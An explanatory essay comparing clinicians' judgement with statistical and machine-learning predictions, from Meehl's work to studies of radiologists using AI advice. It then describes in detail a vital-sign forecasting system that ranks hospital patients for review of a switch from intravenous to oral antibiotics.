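Physicians often learn things at the bedside that the record lacks, but they may not decide better than software would from the record alone. Researchers have compared expert judgement with simple statistical rules for about a century, and the rules have usually done as well or better.

### Rules against experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula predicts more accurately when both have the same data. He considered questions with only a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released.

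In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) describes one of the earliest examples. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave men who came before the Illinois parole board 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether they had held a job. He predicted that men with at least ten points would keep to their parole. His predictions were correct for 86% of the men he expected to succeed and 51% of those he expected to fail. Two prison psychiatrists' predictions were correct for 85% and 80% of the men they expected to succeed, and for about 30% and 51% of those they expected to fail. The psychiatrists could label difficult cases "uncertain", while Burgess made a prediction for everyone.

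The main meta-analysis, which Grove and colleagues published in 2000, covered 136 such comparisons. The rule was more accurate than the experts by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, and within about five points of them in 48%. The experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In a second meta-analysis, from 2006, which covered 48 comparisons, the rule did better in 52%, the expert in 10% and neither in 38%.

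Recht argues that this result is close to inevitable once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average error. Take all the patients who have exactly the same data, and suppose that a share q of them will have the event. A forecaster who has only that data must give them all the same probability p, so the average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected squared error of a forecast p is smallest when p equals the true rate q, where it is q(1 − q). As long as the rates stay the same, a formula that forecasts the past rate for each kind of patient therefore gives the best forecast the data allow, and an expert with the same data can at best match it.

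The argument assumes that the expert and the formula have the same data, but a clinician who has examined two patients with identical records can give them different forecasts. It also assumes that rates stay the same, which is doubtful in practice. Recht notes that hospitals may leave a medical risk score unchanged for decades, although such scores lose accuracy within years.

The evidence from medical diagnosis is also less one-sided than the overall figures. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and clinicians mostly to where each sets the threshold for calling a result positive. A doctor who sets a low threshold to avoid missing cases will raise more false alarms than a rule with a higher one, and will look less accurate even if both are equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

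### The broken leg

Meehl knew that a person can know a fact that a formula lacks. In his example, a formula gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. The hospital equivalent might be a patient whose laboratory results all support discharge. His wife was going to look after him at home, but she was admitted to hospital herself this morning.

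The usual reply is that people too often think they see a "broken leg", a fact outside the record that justifies overriding the system. A real one is rare, easy to recognise and almost decisive. Most reasons for an override are weaker, such as the patient looking well or reminding the doctor of someone who did badly.

Suppose the formula predicts that Glotz will go to the cinema on each of 100 Fridays, and it is right on 90. A friend overrides it on 12 of those Fridays, predicting that he will stay away, and is right on four and wrong on eight. That leaves 90 + 4 − 8 = 86 correct predictions, so the formula would have done better alone. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them are right, which is hard to achieve against a formula that is right 90% of the time. In medicine the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally bad, so keeping a patient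 in for an extra night may be worthwhile even if the worry is justified only one time in five.

Meehl argued that when a clinician says a case is different, somebody should check how often he is right when he says so, and ignore him if he still does worse than the formula. Recht objects to letting averages settle the matter, because doctors and judges consider benefits that no score includes, and a patient cares more about his own case than about the average. This is a good reason to be careful about what hospitals measure, but it doesn't support the claim that information outside the record leads to better predictions, because that claim is about how often clinicians are right.

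### Doctors who know more than the score

A person can have valuable information and still predict badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that is the sum of two numbers and random noise. A formula uses only the first number, but uses its exact value. An expert sees both numbers but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and is somewhat inconsistent. The formula can be much more accurate, even though the expert knows something about the second number that cannot be calculated from the first. Comparing their accuracy would therefore not show whether the expert had anything to add.

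The researchers looked for the same pattern among 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding from the gut. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score, adds points for eight items, including blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests and whether the patient fainted. The points for one of the blood tests depend on the patient's sex. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

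The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or came back to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of the patients had one of these outcomes.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the physicians chose | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
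| Everyone scoring above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The last rule is by far the most accurate, but no hospital would use it because it would send home 27% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome. The physicians clearly weren't trying to maximise accuracy. The fairest comparison is with the rule that admits everyone scoring above 0, because it has the same sensitivity as the physicians, and they did slightly better than it. Going by the rounded percentages, the guideline rule would have missed about 15 more patients than the physicians did and avoided about 190 unnecessary admissions. The better choice depends on how much worse a missed bleed is than an unnecessary night in hospital.

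To find out whether the physicians knew anything beyond the score's nine inputs, Alur and colleagues used a test that works as follows:

1. Pair up patients who are identical on all nine inputs.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the physicians' two decisions. Do this for every pair to get one shuffled set of decisions, and repeat until there are 1,000 shuffled sets.
3. Count how many of the shuffled sets match the patients' outcomes at least as well as the real decisions do.

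If physicians had nothing useful beyond the nine inputs, their real decisions would do about as well as the shuffled ones. With 1,000 pairs, none of the shuffled sets did as well as the real decisions. Most pairs could not affect the result, because the physicians made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. In 42 of the remaining 44 pairs, the physicians had admitted the patient who went on to have the bad outcome and sent the other one home.

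This is strong evidence that the physicians used information the score leaves out, but that information could still be in the record. The paper's example is blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but aren't included in the score. They are often listed in a patient's prescriptions, so a better model could use them too, although the record may lack this information for a patient who has had little contact with the health system.

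The physicians' decisions may also have affected the outcomes. Patients sent home were counted as having a bad outcome only if they died or came back, while patients in hospital were also counted if they had a procedure. A different doctor, usually a specialist, decided whether to do the procedure, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### Patients whom no model can separate

Matching identical patients stops working as the data get richer. Even with nine simple inputs, 2,893 of these patients fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. With a full health record or an X-ray, almost every patient is unique.

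Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore use a looser idea. Instead of asking whether two patients have the same data, they ask whether any available model can use the data to tell which of them is more likely to be ill. They first fix a class of models, F, which might be eight particular X-ray programs or all decision trees up to a certain size. A group of patients S is indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

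|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Here X is the data, f(X) is the model's prediction, and Y is the outcome, for example 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and zero when they have no linear relationship. α is a small tolerance. In words, patients in this group who get higher scores from a model are hardly more likely to be ill than the rest of the group.

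The test is then whether the clinician's judgement, Ŷ, still predicts the outcome within the group. If it does, the clinician is adding something that none of the models can. The theorem gives a minimum for how much. For every model f in the class,

E[(Y − γ − βŶ)²] + 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α

where E and Cov are the average and the covariance within the group, Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, and γ + βŶ is the straight line that best predicts the outcome from the clinician's judgement. The left side contains the error of a forecast that uses only that judgement, and the right side contains the error of the model. So the first beats the second by at least four times the squared covariance, apart from the small allowance 2α.

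The proof has two steps. First, no model in the class can beat a single constant forecast by more than 2α within the group, because its predictions barely vary with the outcome. Second, the straight line beats the constant by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² divided by the variance of Ŷ. Since Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most ¼, so this improvement is at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)².

#### A worked example

Suppose 30 of 100 patients are ill, and no model can distinguish them from the rest. The best prediction is then a 30% chance of illness for every patient, which has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

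A clinician now sees all 100 patients and marks 40 as worrying. Of these 40, 24 are ill, and so are 6 of the other 60. A forecaster who knows these rates will give each marked patient a 60% chance and each unmarked patient a 10% chance. The error is then

0.4 × (0.6 × 0.4) + 0.6 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.096 + 0.054 = 0.15

The improvement is 0.06, slightly more than the theorem guarantees. The covariance is the share of patients who are both marked and ill, minus the share marked times the share ill, or 0.24 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The guaranteed improvement is therefore 4 × 0.12² = 0.0576.

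The result depends on how the forecaster uses the marks. If the software treated them as certain, giving marked patients a 100% chance of being ill and the rest 0%, it would be completely wrong about 16 healthy patients and 6 ill ones. Its error would be 0.22, which is worse than if it ignored the clinician. The first forecast used the same marks but gave them the right weight.

To do this, a hospital would need records of past cases that include the clinician's judgement, the model's inputs and the outcome. The guarantee holds only on average, and only while patients and clinicians remain similar to those in the past cases. If the clinician's judgement is useless for some group, β is zero and the forecast does not use it there.

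#### Chest X-rays

The researchers applied the idea to eight leading programs from a public competition in reading chest X-rays. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, in 500 X-rays. Five radiologists voted on the right answer for each image, and three others were the clinicians being tested. Overall, these three were about as good as the programs.

All eight programs answered "yes" for 148 of the patients, or 29.6%. For these patients, each of the three radiologists did better than every program on a standard measure of correlation with the right answer. Alur and colleagues' percentages imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 did not.

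| Reader | Ill patients missed (of 106) | Healthy patients recognised (of 42) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight programs | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 17 | 18 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 29 | 20 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 7 | 8 | 41 |

The radiologists could tell to some extent which of these patients were ill, while the programs' yes-or-no answers did not distinguish between them. But letting the first radiologist overrule the programs would have spared 18 healthy patients a false alarm and missed 17 ill ones. Her "no" is better used as evidence, since it lowers the chance of illness from 72% to 49%. That might justify another look, but not sending the patient home. Human judgement could therefore modestly improve predictions in a group containing nearly 30% of the patients. This doesn't mean that the radiologists were right and the programs wrong in 30% of cases.

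The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so what they added came from something in the image that the eight programs missed, and a better program might find it too. The researchers regard the result as a lower bound on what radiologists can add, since in practice they would know more about the patient. The reference standard may also favour the radiologists a little, because it was the majority view of other radiologists.

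#### The bleeding patients again

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) returned to the emergency department patients with the new method. They used most of the patients to build a predictor that no small decision tree could noticeably improve, then grouped patients by its predictions, which gave seven groups instead of 669. Among the 724 patients held back for testing, the physicians' decisions still tended to predict who would have a bad outcome within groups.

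Adding those decisions to the forecast reduced the squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, or about 6%, but the margins of error overlap a good deal, so the improvement could be due to chance. The earlier test was fairly convincing evidence that the physicians knew something useful. On average, that knowledge seems to add little to the forecast, at least when it is recorded only as a yes-or-no decision by physicians who admit 86% of their patients. Asking them for a probability, or for their reasons, would probably preserve more of what they know. The benefit also varied between groups, so a hospital could in principle use such a test to choose which cases need a physician.

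### Radiologists with more information

These studies used records of decisions that clinicians had already made. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) instead ran an experiment in which they controlled what each clinician saw. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI model's predictions, or both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI model used.

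For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability of two broad kinds of abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists and measured how far each probability was from the specialists' yes or no. The typical distance was 0.22.

Seeing the clinical history reduced this distance by 4.0%, or roughly 0.01. The effect is small but statistically significant, so the radiologists did use information that the model lacked. Some of the effect may have arisen because the specialists who set the standard had also seen the history. The history came from the patient's record, so a newer model could read it, and no radiologist in the experiment met a patient. The result therefore supports the idea that context helps, but gives little indication of how much seeing the patient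 at the bedside would add.

The AI model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their own assessments 18.3% closer to them, but on average became no more accurate. The predictions improved accuracy when the model predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and reduced it when the model's prediction was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been uncertain, but made those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong, and usually right, less accurate.

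A simple statistical formula could make better use of the same opinions. The AI model alone had an AUROC of 0.85. When Agarwal and colleagues combined the model's prediction with a radiologist's estimate, made without seeing that prediction, the AUROC rose to 0.88. The radiologists knew things that the model did not, but they lost the benefit when they combined the two in their heads.

#### Two mistakes in weighing evidence

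The researchers explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In simplified form,

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of a piece of evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. A perfect reasoner would count both the AI's evidence and their own at full strength, giving each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

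Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. The AI then gives a warning that would multiply the odds by 4 for someone who had not seen the image. But the warning is based mostly on the same shadow, so she should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which gives odds of 0.75, or 43%. If she treats the warning as fresh evidence, she gets odds of 2, or 67%. If she also gives it only half the proper weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by the square root of 4, which is 2, and gets 50%, which is still too high because the two mistakes only partly cancel.

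Counting the same evidence twice can make the AI's advice harmful by pushing the radiologist past the right answer, whereas underweighting the advice would only keep her from moving far enough toward it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, and they had already studied 50 example cases with the AI's output, so neither more effort nor a short introduction is likely to correct the mistakes.

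The experiment used an academic AI model from 2019, and current models are much better. A better model would change how much radiologists could add, but it would not obviously change how they combine its assessment with their own. Double counting could even become more common as models detect more of what radiologists see.

### Testing for heart attack

Both of the radiologists' mistakes concern a machine's advice, but doctors can also misjudge what they learn from the patient. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how physicians decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model to estimate each patient's risk and looked for decisions that didn't fit the estimate. A physician who tests a patient rated low-risk may have noticed something that isn't in the model's data, or may be making a mistake. The researchers used patients' outcomes to distinguish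 the two.

Testing low-risk patients didn't benefit them, though it should have if physicians had good private reasons for ordering the tests. Physicians also left many high-risk patients untested, and some of them went on to suffer serious harm. Pressure to test more, or to test less, can't easily explain both errors.

Untested patients are hard to study because they have no test result and physicians may have had good reasons not to test them. So Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared patients across hospital shifts. Physicians test more patients on some shifts than on others, and which shift a patient arrives on is largely chance. If physicians were right to leave certain high-risk patients untested, similar patients who arrived on shifts with more testing should have done no better. The researchers report that this comparison confirmed their findings.

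They offer two possible reasons for the errors, though they regard the evidence as only suggestive. Physicians seem to use too simple a model of risk, and they seem to give too much weight to signs that are striking or typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. The second reason is a particular problem for the argument from side information. What a clinician learns at the bedside is often vivid, such as the sight of a patient clutching his chest or a frightened relative, and clinicians may give it too much weight because it is vivid.

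This is compatible with the study of bleeding patients, in which physicians could tell apart patients with the same score. A physician can be good at seeing which of two similar patients is sicker and still test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. A hospital could check for both the skill and the errors by asking clinicians to give a reason whenever they disagree with a flag, then tracking what happens to the patient. It might find that "nobody at home to help" is nearly always a good reason to keep someone in hospital, while "doesn't look right" is a good reason only from some clinicians.

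## How does a system that ranks patients for review work?

Hospitals often start treating a serious infection with intravenous antibiotics, which reach a high concentration in the blood quickly and reliably. Once the patient is recovering, tablets often work just as well, and changing to them is called the IV-to-oral switch. When to switch depends partly on measurements that software handles well, such as temperature and heart rate, and partly on wounds, scans and bedside findings, which the structured record captures poorly. Ross and colleagues built a system in London that processes the measurements and leaves the rest to a reviewer.

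### Late switches and too few reviewers

In England, 19% of patients stay on intravenous antibiotics after they meet the criteria for switching to oral ones. The delay matters because a tube in a vein lets bacteria into the blood, takes up nurses' time and can keep a patient in hospital. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Switching patients from IV to oral antimicrobials* estimates that cutting the average intravenous course in England from 3.5 days to 2.5 would prevent about 2,570 bloodstream infections. It also reports a 2022 audit of 34 English hospital trusts, in which patients suitable for a switch had already had an average of 1.6 unnecessary days of intravenous treatment. The reasons it gives for the delay include the hierarchy of medical teams, workload and a belief that intravenous drugs are stronger.

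The decision to switch a patient from intravenous to oral antimicrobials depends on clinical stability and oral suitability. Clinical stability means the patient is improving and likely to stay well. Oral suitability means the patient can swallow and absorb a tablet, and a suitable drug exists in that form. The UK Health Security Agency led the development of the *National antimicrobial intravenous-to-oral switch (IVOS) criteria for prompt switch for adults*, which cover both. Under these criteria, clinicians should consider a switch within 48 hours of the first dose and daily after that.

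Reviewing every patient daily is a lot of work. *Supervised Machine Learning to Identify Hospital Inpatients Needing a Change* (Dutey-Magni, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median English hospital has about 550 inpatients at any time. Roughly 185 of them are on antibiotics, and perhaps 55 of those need their treatment changed or stopped. Most hospitals' infection specialists can't see that many. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that a Welsh team reviewed 63 patients in daily switching rounds at two hospitals during an awareness week.

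Ross and colleagues therefore aim to help specialists choose which patients to see, without automating the switch. Their software estimates only clinical stability, using only vital signs.

### From scattered readings to a score

The system uses five vital signs and a normal range for each. Ross and colleagues set these ranges with the microbiology team at their hospital.

| Vital sign | Normal range |
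|---|---|
| Temperature | 36–38 °C |
| Heart rate | 41–90 beats per minute |
| Breathing rate | 9–20 breaths per minute |
| Systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual figures) | 101–219 mmHg |
| Oxygen saturation | above 94% |

The software makes its predictions at 9 am each day:

1. It collects the past 48 hours of readings for each patient on intravenous antibiotics. A patient needs at least ten readings to be included.
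2. It forecasts the five vital signs from 9 am to 9 pm, with a measure of uncertainty for each forecast.
3. It calculates the chance that all five will stay within their normal ranges for those 12 hours.
4. It sorts the patients by that chance, highest first, which produces the ranked review list.

The second step is the hard one because nurses don't take readings at regular times. One patient may have had a temperature at 6 am and nothing since, while another has had six blood pressures overnight. Ross and colleagues use a neural process, a type of model that accepts readings taken at any time and forecasts values for any later time. It first places the readings on a regular time grid, spreading each over roughly the hour around it. It also records how much data there is at each point, so that a gap doesn't look like a steady value. A neural network then uses patterns along the grid to predict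 a mean and a standard deviation for each vital sign at each future time. To train the London version, the researchers had it forecast about 344,000 stretches of past patients' stays and adjusted it to make the readings that followed as probable as possible.

The forecast describes many possible ways the day could go. If the software draws 1,000 possible 12-hour trajectories for a patient and every vital sign stays in range in 820 of them, the patient's score is 820 ÷ 1,000 = 0.82.

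The standard version of the system takes a shortcut. It forecasts each of the five vital signs at four times, three hours apart, which gives 20 values. For each one, it calculates the chance of being in range and then multiplies the 20 chances together:

score = P(value 1 in range) × P(value 2 in range) × … × P(value 20 in range)

If each chance is 99%, the score is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82 again. Each chance comes from the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts that a patient's heart rate will be 82 at 1:30 pm, with a standard deviation of 5. The upper limit of 90 is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance that the heart rate stays below it is about 95%.

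Multiplying the chances assumes that the 20 values are independent, given the patient's history. They aren't, because a patient with a fast heart rate at noon will probably still have one at three. If two readings each have a 90% chance of being in range, the chance that both are is 81% if they are independent, but 90% if they always move together. The shortcut therefore tends to make scores too low, though this matters less for the order of the list. On the Boston data, Ross and colleagues compared the shortcut with drawing whole trajectories, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. The shortcut ranked patients at least as well.

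### What counts as a correct prediction

To test the system, the researchers checked whether each patient's vital signs stayed in range from 9 am to 9 pm. They divided the 12 hours into four three-hour blocks and took the median reading in each, so that one odd reading among several wouldn't disqualify a patient. If all the medians were in range, they labelled the patient "switch-ready" for that day. The term is misleading outside the paper because it refers only to stable vital signs.

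A block without a reading counts as in range, so a patient could be "switch-ready" based on a single normal temperature if nobody measured anything else all day. Staff at the London hospitals took about six heart rate readings a day on average, so some three-hour blocks were probably empty. Treating missing readings as abnormal would have been worse, because very few patients would then have qualified. But counting them as in range favours patients whom nurses check less often. These are usually the healthier patients, though they may also be on a short-staffed ward.

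The number of patients a hospital counts as "ready" also depends heavily on who sets the ranges. When Ross and colleagues loosened them for the Boston patients, for example by raising the upper limit for heart rate from 90 to 131, the share of days that counted as switch-ready rose from 12.2% to 50.0%. The models still came out in nearly the same order, so the method does not appear to be tied to one set of limits.

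### How well the ranking works

The researchers tested the system on 10,584 admissions to University College London Hospitals from 2024 onwards, and on 6,333 intensive care admissions to a hospital in Boston, from a public database called MIMIC-IV. In both cases they trained the models on earlier admissions. Patients were switch-ready on 40.2% of days in London and 12.2% in Boston, where they were much sicker.

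The researchers also trained three other models to predict the switch-ready label without first forecasting the vital signs. Logistic regression is the simplest. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees. STraTS is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, designed for irregular medical readings. The table gives the number of switch-ready patients among the five top-ranked patients, which is five times the precision at 5.

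| Model | London: AUROC | London: Brier score | London: ready in top five | Boston: AUROC | Boston: Brier score | Boston: ready in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.500 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.107 | 0.6 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 | 0.167 | 4.2 | 0.759 | 0.098 | 1.4 |
| Boosted trees | 0.862 | 0.149 | 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.081 | 1.9 |
| STraTS | 0.870 | 0.157 | 4.5 | 0.886 | 0.159 | 2.0 |
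| Neural process, standard | 0.858 | 0.216 | 4.4 | 0.882 | 0.106 | 2.0 |
| Neural process, tuned | 0.867 | 0.146 | 4.5 | 0.862 | 0.083 | 1.8 |

The first row shows the results a hospital would get by choosing patients at random, and the Brier score it would get by giving every patient the average probability.

A London specialist with time for five reviews a day would see about 4.4 patients with stable vital signs by following the standard system's list, compared with 2.0 by picking at random. In Boston, the figures are 2.0 and 0.6. The Boston result is less certain because admission dates in the database are disguised, so the researchers could only approximate which patients were in hospital on the same day.

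Specialists don't choose patients at random, so random choice is a weak comparison. A stricter one is a rule that assumes each vital sign will stay at its latest value. The rule gives only a yes or no, so it can't rank patients, but in London it was right for about 70% of patient-days, compared with 75% for the standard neural process. In Boston, the figures were 78% and 85%. Most of the useful information in the London forecasts is therefore already in the latest readings, and the system's main advantage is that it ranks every patient.

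Precision at 5 also doesn't count most of the stable patients, because they are further down the list. The London test covered about 41,000 patient-days in at most two years, which averages to at least 56 patients a day. More than 20 of those were switch-ready on an average day, so five reviews would reach fewer than a quarter of them, however well chosen. Having so many stable patients also makes it fairly easy to fill the top five places with them.

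The list also puts the most stable patients first, but they may not gain the most from a review. A patient with a score of 0.75 whom everyone has overlooked for four days would benefit more than one with a score of 0.95 whose doctor will switch her at noon anyway. The test data also include some patients whose intravenous course had ended within the previous 36 hours, who may have had nothing left to switch. A hospital could reduce this problem by leaving those patients out and sorting everyone above a certain score by how long they have been stable.

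#### Calibration

The standard neural process is good at ranking patients, but its probabilities are too low. In London its Brier score was 0.216, only a little better than the 0.240 from giving every patient a 40.2% chance. In Boston the two scores were practically equal.

Ross and colleagues trace this to unusual readings, such as when a sensor slips off a finger or a patient's heart rate jumps for a minute as he gets out of bed. The model describes its uncertainty with a normal distribution, which treats such extreme values as almost impossible, so each one adds a large penalty in training. Making all the forecasts more uncertain reduces the penalty. The score is calculated by multiplying the probabilities for the 20 values, so a small underestimate in each makes the score much too low. If the true chance of being in range is 99% for each value but the model puts it at 97%, the score drops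 from 0.82 to 0.54.

The tuned version fixes this with an additional network, which the researchers trained on the switch-ready labels. It has the best Brier score in London, and they recommend it wherever someone will read the probability itself and not just the order of the list. (They describe STraTS as well calibrated too, but that can't be right for Boston, where its Brier score is worse than that of a constant forecast.)

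The tuned version has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss at length. Its probability no longer follows from the vital-sign forecasts the clinician can see. The two could disagree, for example when a forecast looks fine but the score is low, and the clinician couldn't tell why.

### Why forecast at all?

Boosted trees rank patients about as well as the neural process does and took about a minute to train. STraTS has a slightly higher AUROC on both datasets. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this but prefer forecasts for other reasons.

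The main advantage of a forecast is that a clinician can check it. If a patient is third on the list, the reviewer can open the forecast, see a predicted temperature of about 37.2 °C and a predicted heart rate in the low 80s all day, and compare them with the patient in front of her. A bare probability from boosted trees gives her nothing to compare. The forecast doesn't show why the model predicts those values, though, and nobody has yet tested whether seeing these forecasts helps reviewers spot the model's mistakes.

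The other reason is that a hospital can change the normal ranges without retraining the model, because they are applied after the forecast. The researchers give the example of a patient on a ventilator. The machine sets the patient's breathing rate, so a normal rate isn't a sign of recovery, and a clinician can remove breathing rate from the calculation.

They tried this on the Boston data by leaving out breathing rate for everyone, both in the score and in the definition of switch-ready. The share of switch-ready days rose from 12.2% to 27.2%, and the AUROC fell from 0.882 to 0.844. Precision at 5 rose to 0.624, mainly because there were more than twice as many suitable patients to find. The top five had 2.3 times as many suitable patients as a random choice would, down from 3.2 times.

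The test shows that the ranking holds up after the change, but dropping a vital sign doesn't solve the problem in the ventilator example. The score is a product of chances, none of which can be more than 1, so removing some of them can only raise it. Suppose the patient on the ventilator has a score of 0.82, and the chance that his breathing rate stays in range is 0.95. Dropping breathing rate raises his score to 0.82 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.86, and he moves up the list although the clinician now has less evidence that he is well. The same would happen with a patient taking paracetamol that hides a fever. To be cautious with such patients, a hospital would have to tighten the limits for the other vital signs or mark the score as less reliable.

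Leaving a vital sign out of the score works much better when it is abnormal for a reason unrelated to the infection. Someone with chronic lung disease may live with an oxygen saturation of 90%, and would never reach the top of the list under the standard limits. Lowering the limit for that patient immediately gives a more sensible score.

The main benefit of avoiding retraining is that a hospital doesn't have to test and maintain a separate model for every combination of the five vital signs. It saves little computing time, because the hospital could train a set of boosted trees for each of the 31 combinations in about half an hour in total. Only the standard version avoids retraining, because the tuned version learns its probabilities from one fixed set of ranges.

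### Learning from what doctors did

Ross and colleagues' more important choice was to predict what will happen to the patient and not what the doctor will do. Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2024) had earlier taken the other approach in *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making*. They trained a neural network on vital signs and measures of consciousness from intensive care records to predict how doctors had given antibiotics each day. A day on intravenous antibiotics counted as "don't switch", and a day on oral antibiotics alone counted as "switch". The better of their two models had an AUROC of 0.80, and 0.72 on records from a different group of hospitals. They used two thresholds to turn its output into a traffic light showing "don't switch", "potentially" or "switch".

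A model trained on doctors' past decisions can repeat their delays, because doctors often switched patients from the drip to tablets later than they could have. Suppose 100 patients have had normal vital signs for a day and could all safely take tablets, but their doctors switch only 30 of them. A model that learns this pattern perfectly will give each such patient a 30% chance of being switched. If it recommends switching only above 50%, it will recommend that the next doctor continue the drip, even though tablets would be safe.

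Copying past decisions harms a ranking less than it harms yes-or-no advice, because stable patients whose switch doctors often delay would still rank above sicker patients whom doctors almost never switch. The ranking gets worse when some doctors delay more than others. If surgeons switch 20 of every 100 stable patients and physicians switch 50, and the data indicate which group is treating each patient, the model will rank the surgeons' patients lower, even though they most need review.

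A model trained on many doctors' decisions learns roughly what most of them do, so it can flag a patient whose own doctor is unusually slow. Ross and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they say that such a model can at best reproduce the doctors' flawed behaviour. At its more lenient threshold, Bolton and colleagues' better model recommended a switch earlier than the actual one for 51% of patients, on the same day for 38% and later for 11%. Some of the early recommendations were probably good, but the evaluation counted them all as errors because it defined the doctor's decision as the right answer. This means it can't distinguish a useful prompt from a dangerous one. The model also can't correct a delay that most doctors share, and Bolton and colleagues say that its suggestions may be out of date because they rest on past prescribing.

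It is also hard to tell from prescriptions when a switch took place. For example, intravenous antibiotics can cause a gut infection with the bacterium *C. difficile*, and in serious cases doctors stop the drip and give oral vancomycin for the new infection. In the data, this looks like a successful switch.

Raehse, Schlapbach and Chopard (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs*, argue for still using past decisions. They accept that their models will probably learn local habits and biases, and that the size of the effect is hard to estimate. But they note that records of past decisions are plentiful and that the models are meant only to flag days that may deserve a review. This is reasonable if a specialist reviews each flagged case, though it doesn't help patients the models miss because they learned local habits.

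#### Learning from specialists

Dutey-Magni and colleagues took an intermediate approach at the same London hospital group. They trained their model on 2,625 recommendations that infection specialists had made when reviewing other doctors' antibiotic prescriptions. These recommendations are better examples to learn from than routine practice, and they can reflect information from notes, scans and conversations with ward staff.

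The researchers then tested the model on 358 new patient reviews. In 145 of them, the specialists recommended stopping or changing an antibiotic. Reviewing only the 30% of patients the model ranked highest would have found 68 of these cases, a precision of about 64%. Reviewing a random 30% would have found 43, a precision of about 41%. The model's AUROC was 0.70, below the researchers' target of 0.75.

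This is much lower than Ross and colleagues' 0.86, but their task is much easier. Predicting whether vital signs will stay normal from the same vital signs two days earlier and up to that morning depends mostly on physiology. Predicting what a specialist will recommend also requires the information that led to the recommendation, and much of that isn't in coded fields. The questions also differ, because Dutey-Magni and colleagues included every kind of change to an antibiotic. Still, a hospital that cares about the final decision should probably pay more attention to the lower figure.

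### Two patients with the same score

Two invented patients, Mrs Ellis and Mr Shah, are on their third day of intravenous antibiotics. Both have a temperature of 37.1 °C, a heart rate of 78, a breathing rate of 16, a systolic blood pressure of 124 and an oxygen saturation of 97%. Their readings over the past 48 hours are also the same, so both score 0.82 and share third place on the list.

Mrs Ellis has pneumonia. The infection pharmacist reviews her using the UK's *Antimicrobial IVOS decision aid for adults*. Mrs Ellis has none of the infections that need special consideration. She can swallow safely, hasn't vomited in the past 24 hours and has no problem absorbing food or drugs. The pharmacist has no reason to think she won't take her tablets. She is coughing less, and her white cell count and C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, are returning to normal. A suitable tablet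 exists, and it doesn't interact with her other drugs. The pharmacist suggests to her doctor that she switch from intravenous to oral treatment, and the doctor makes the change that afternoon.

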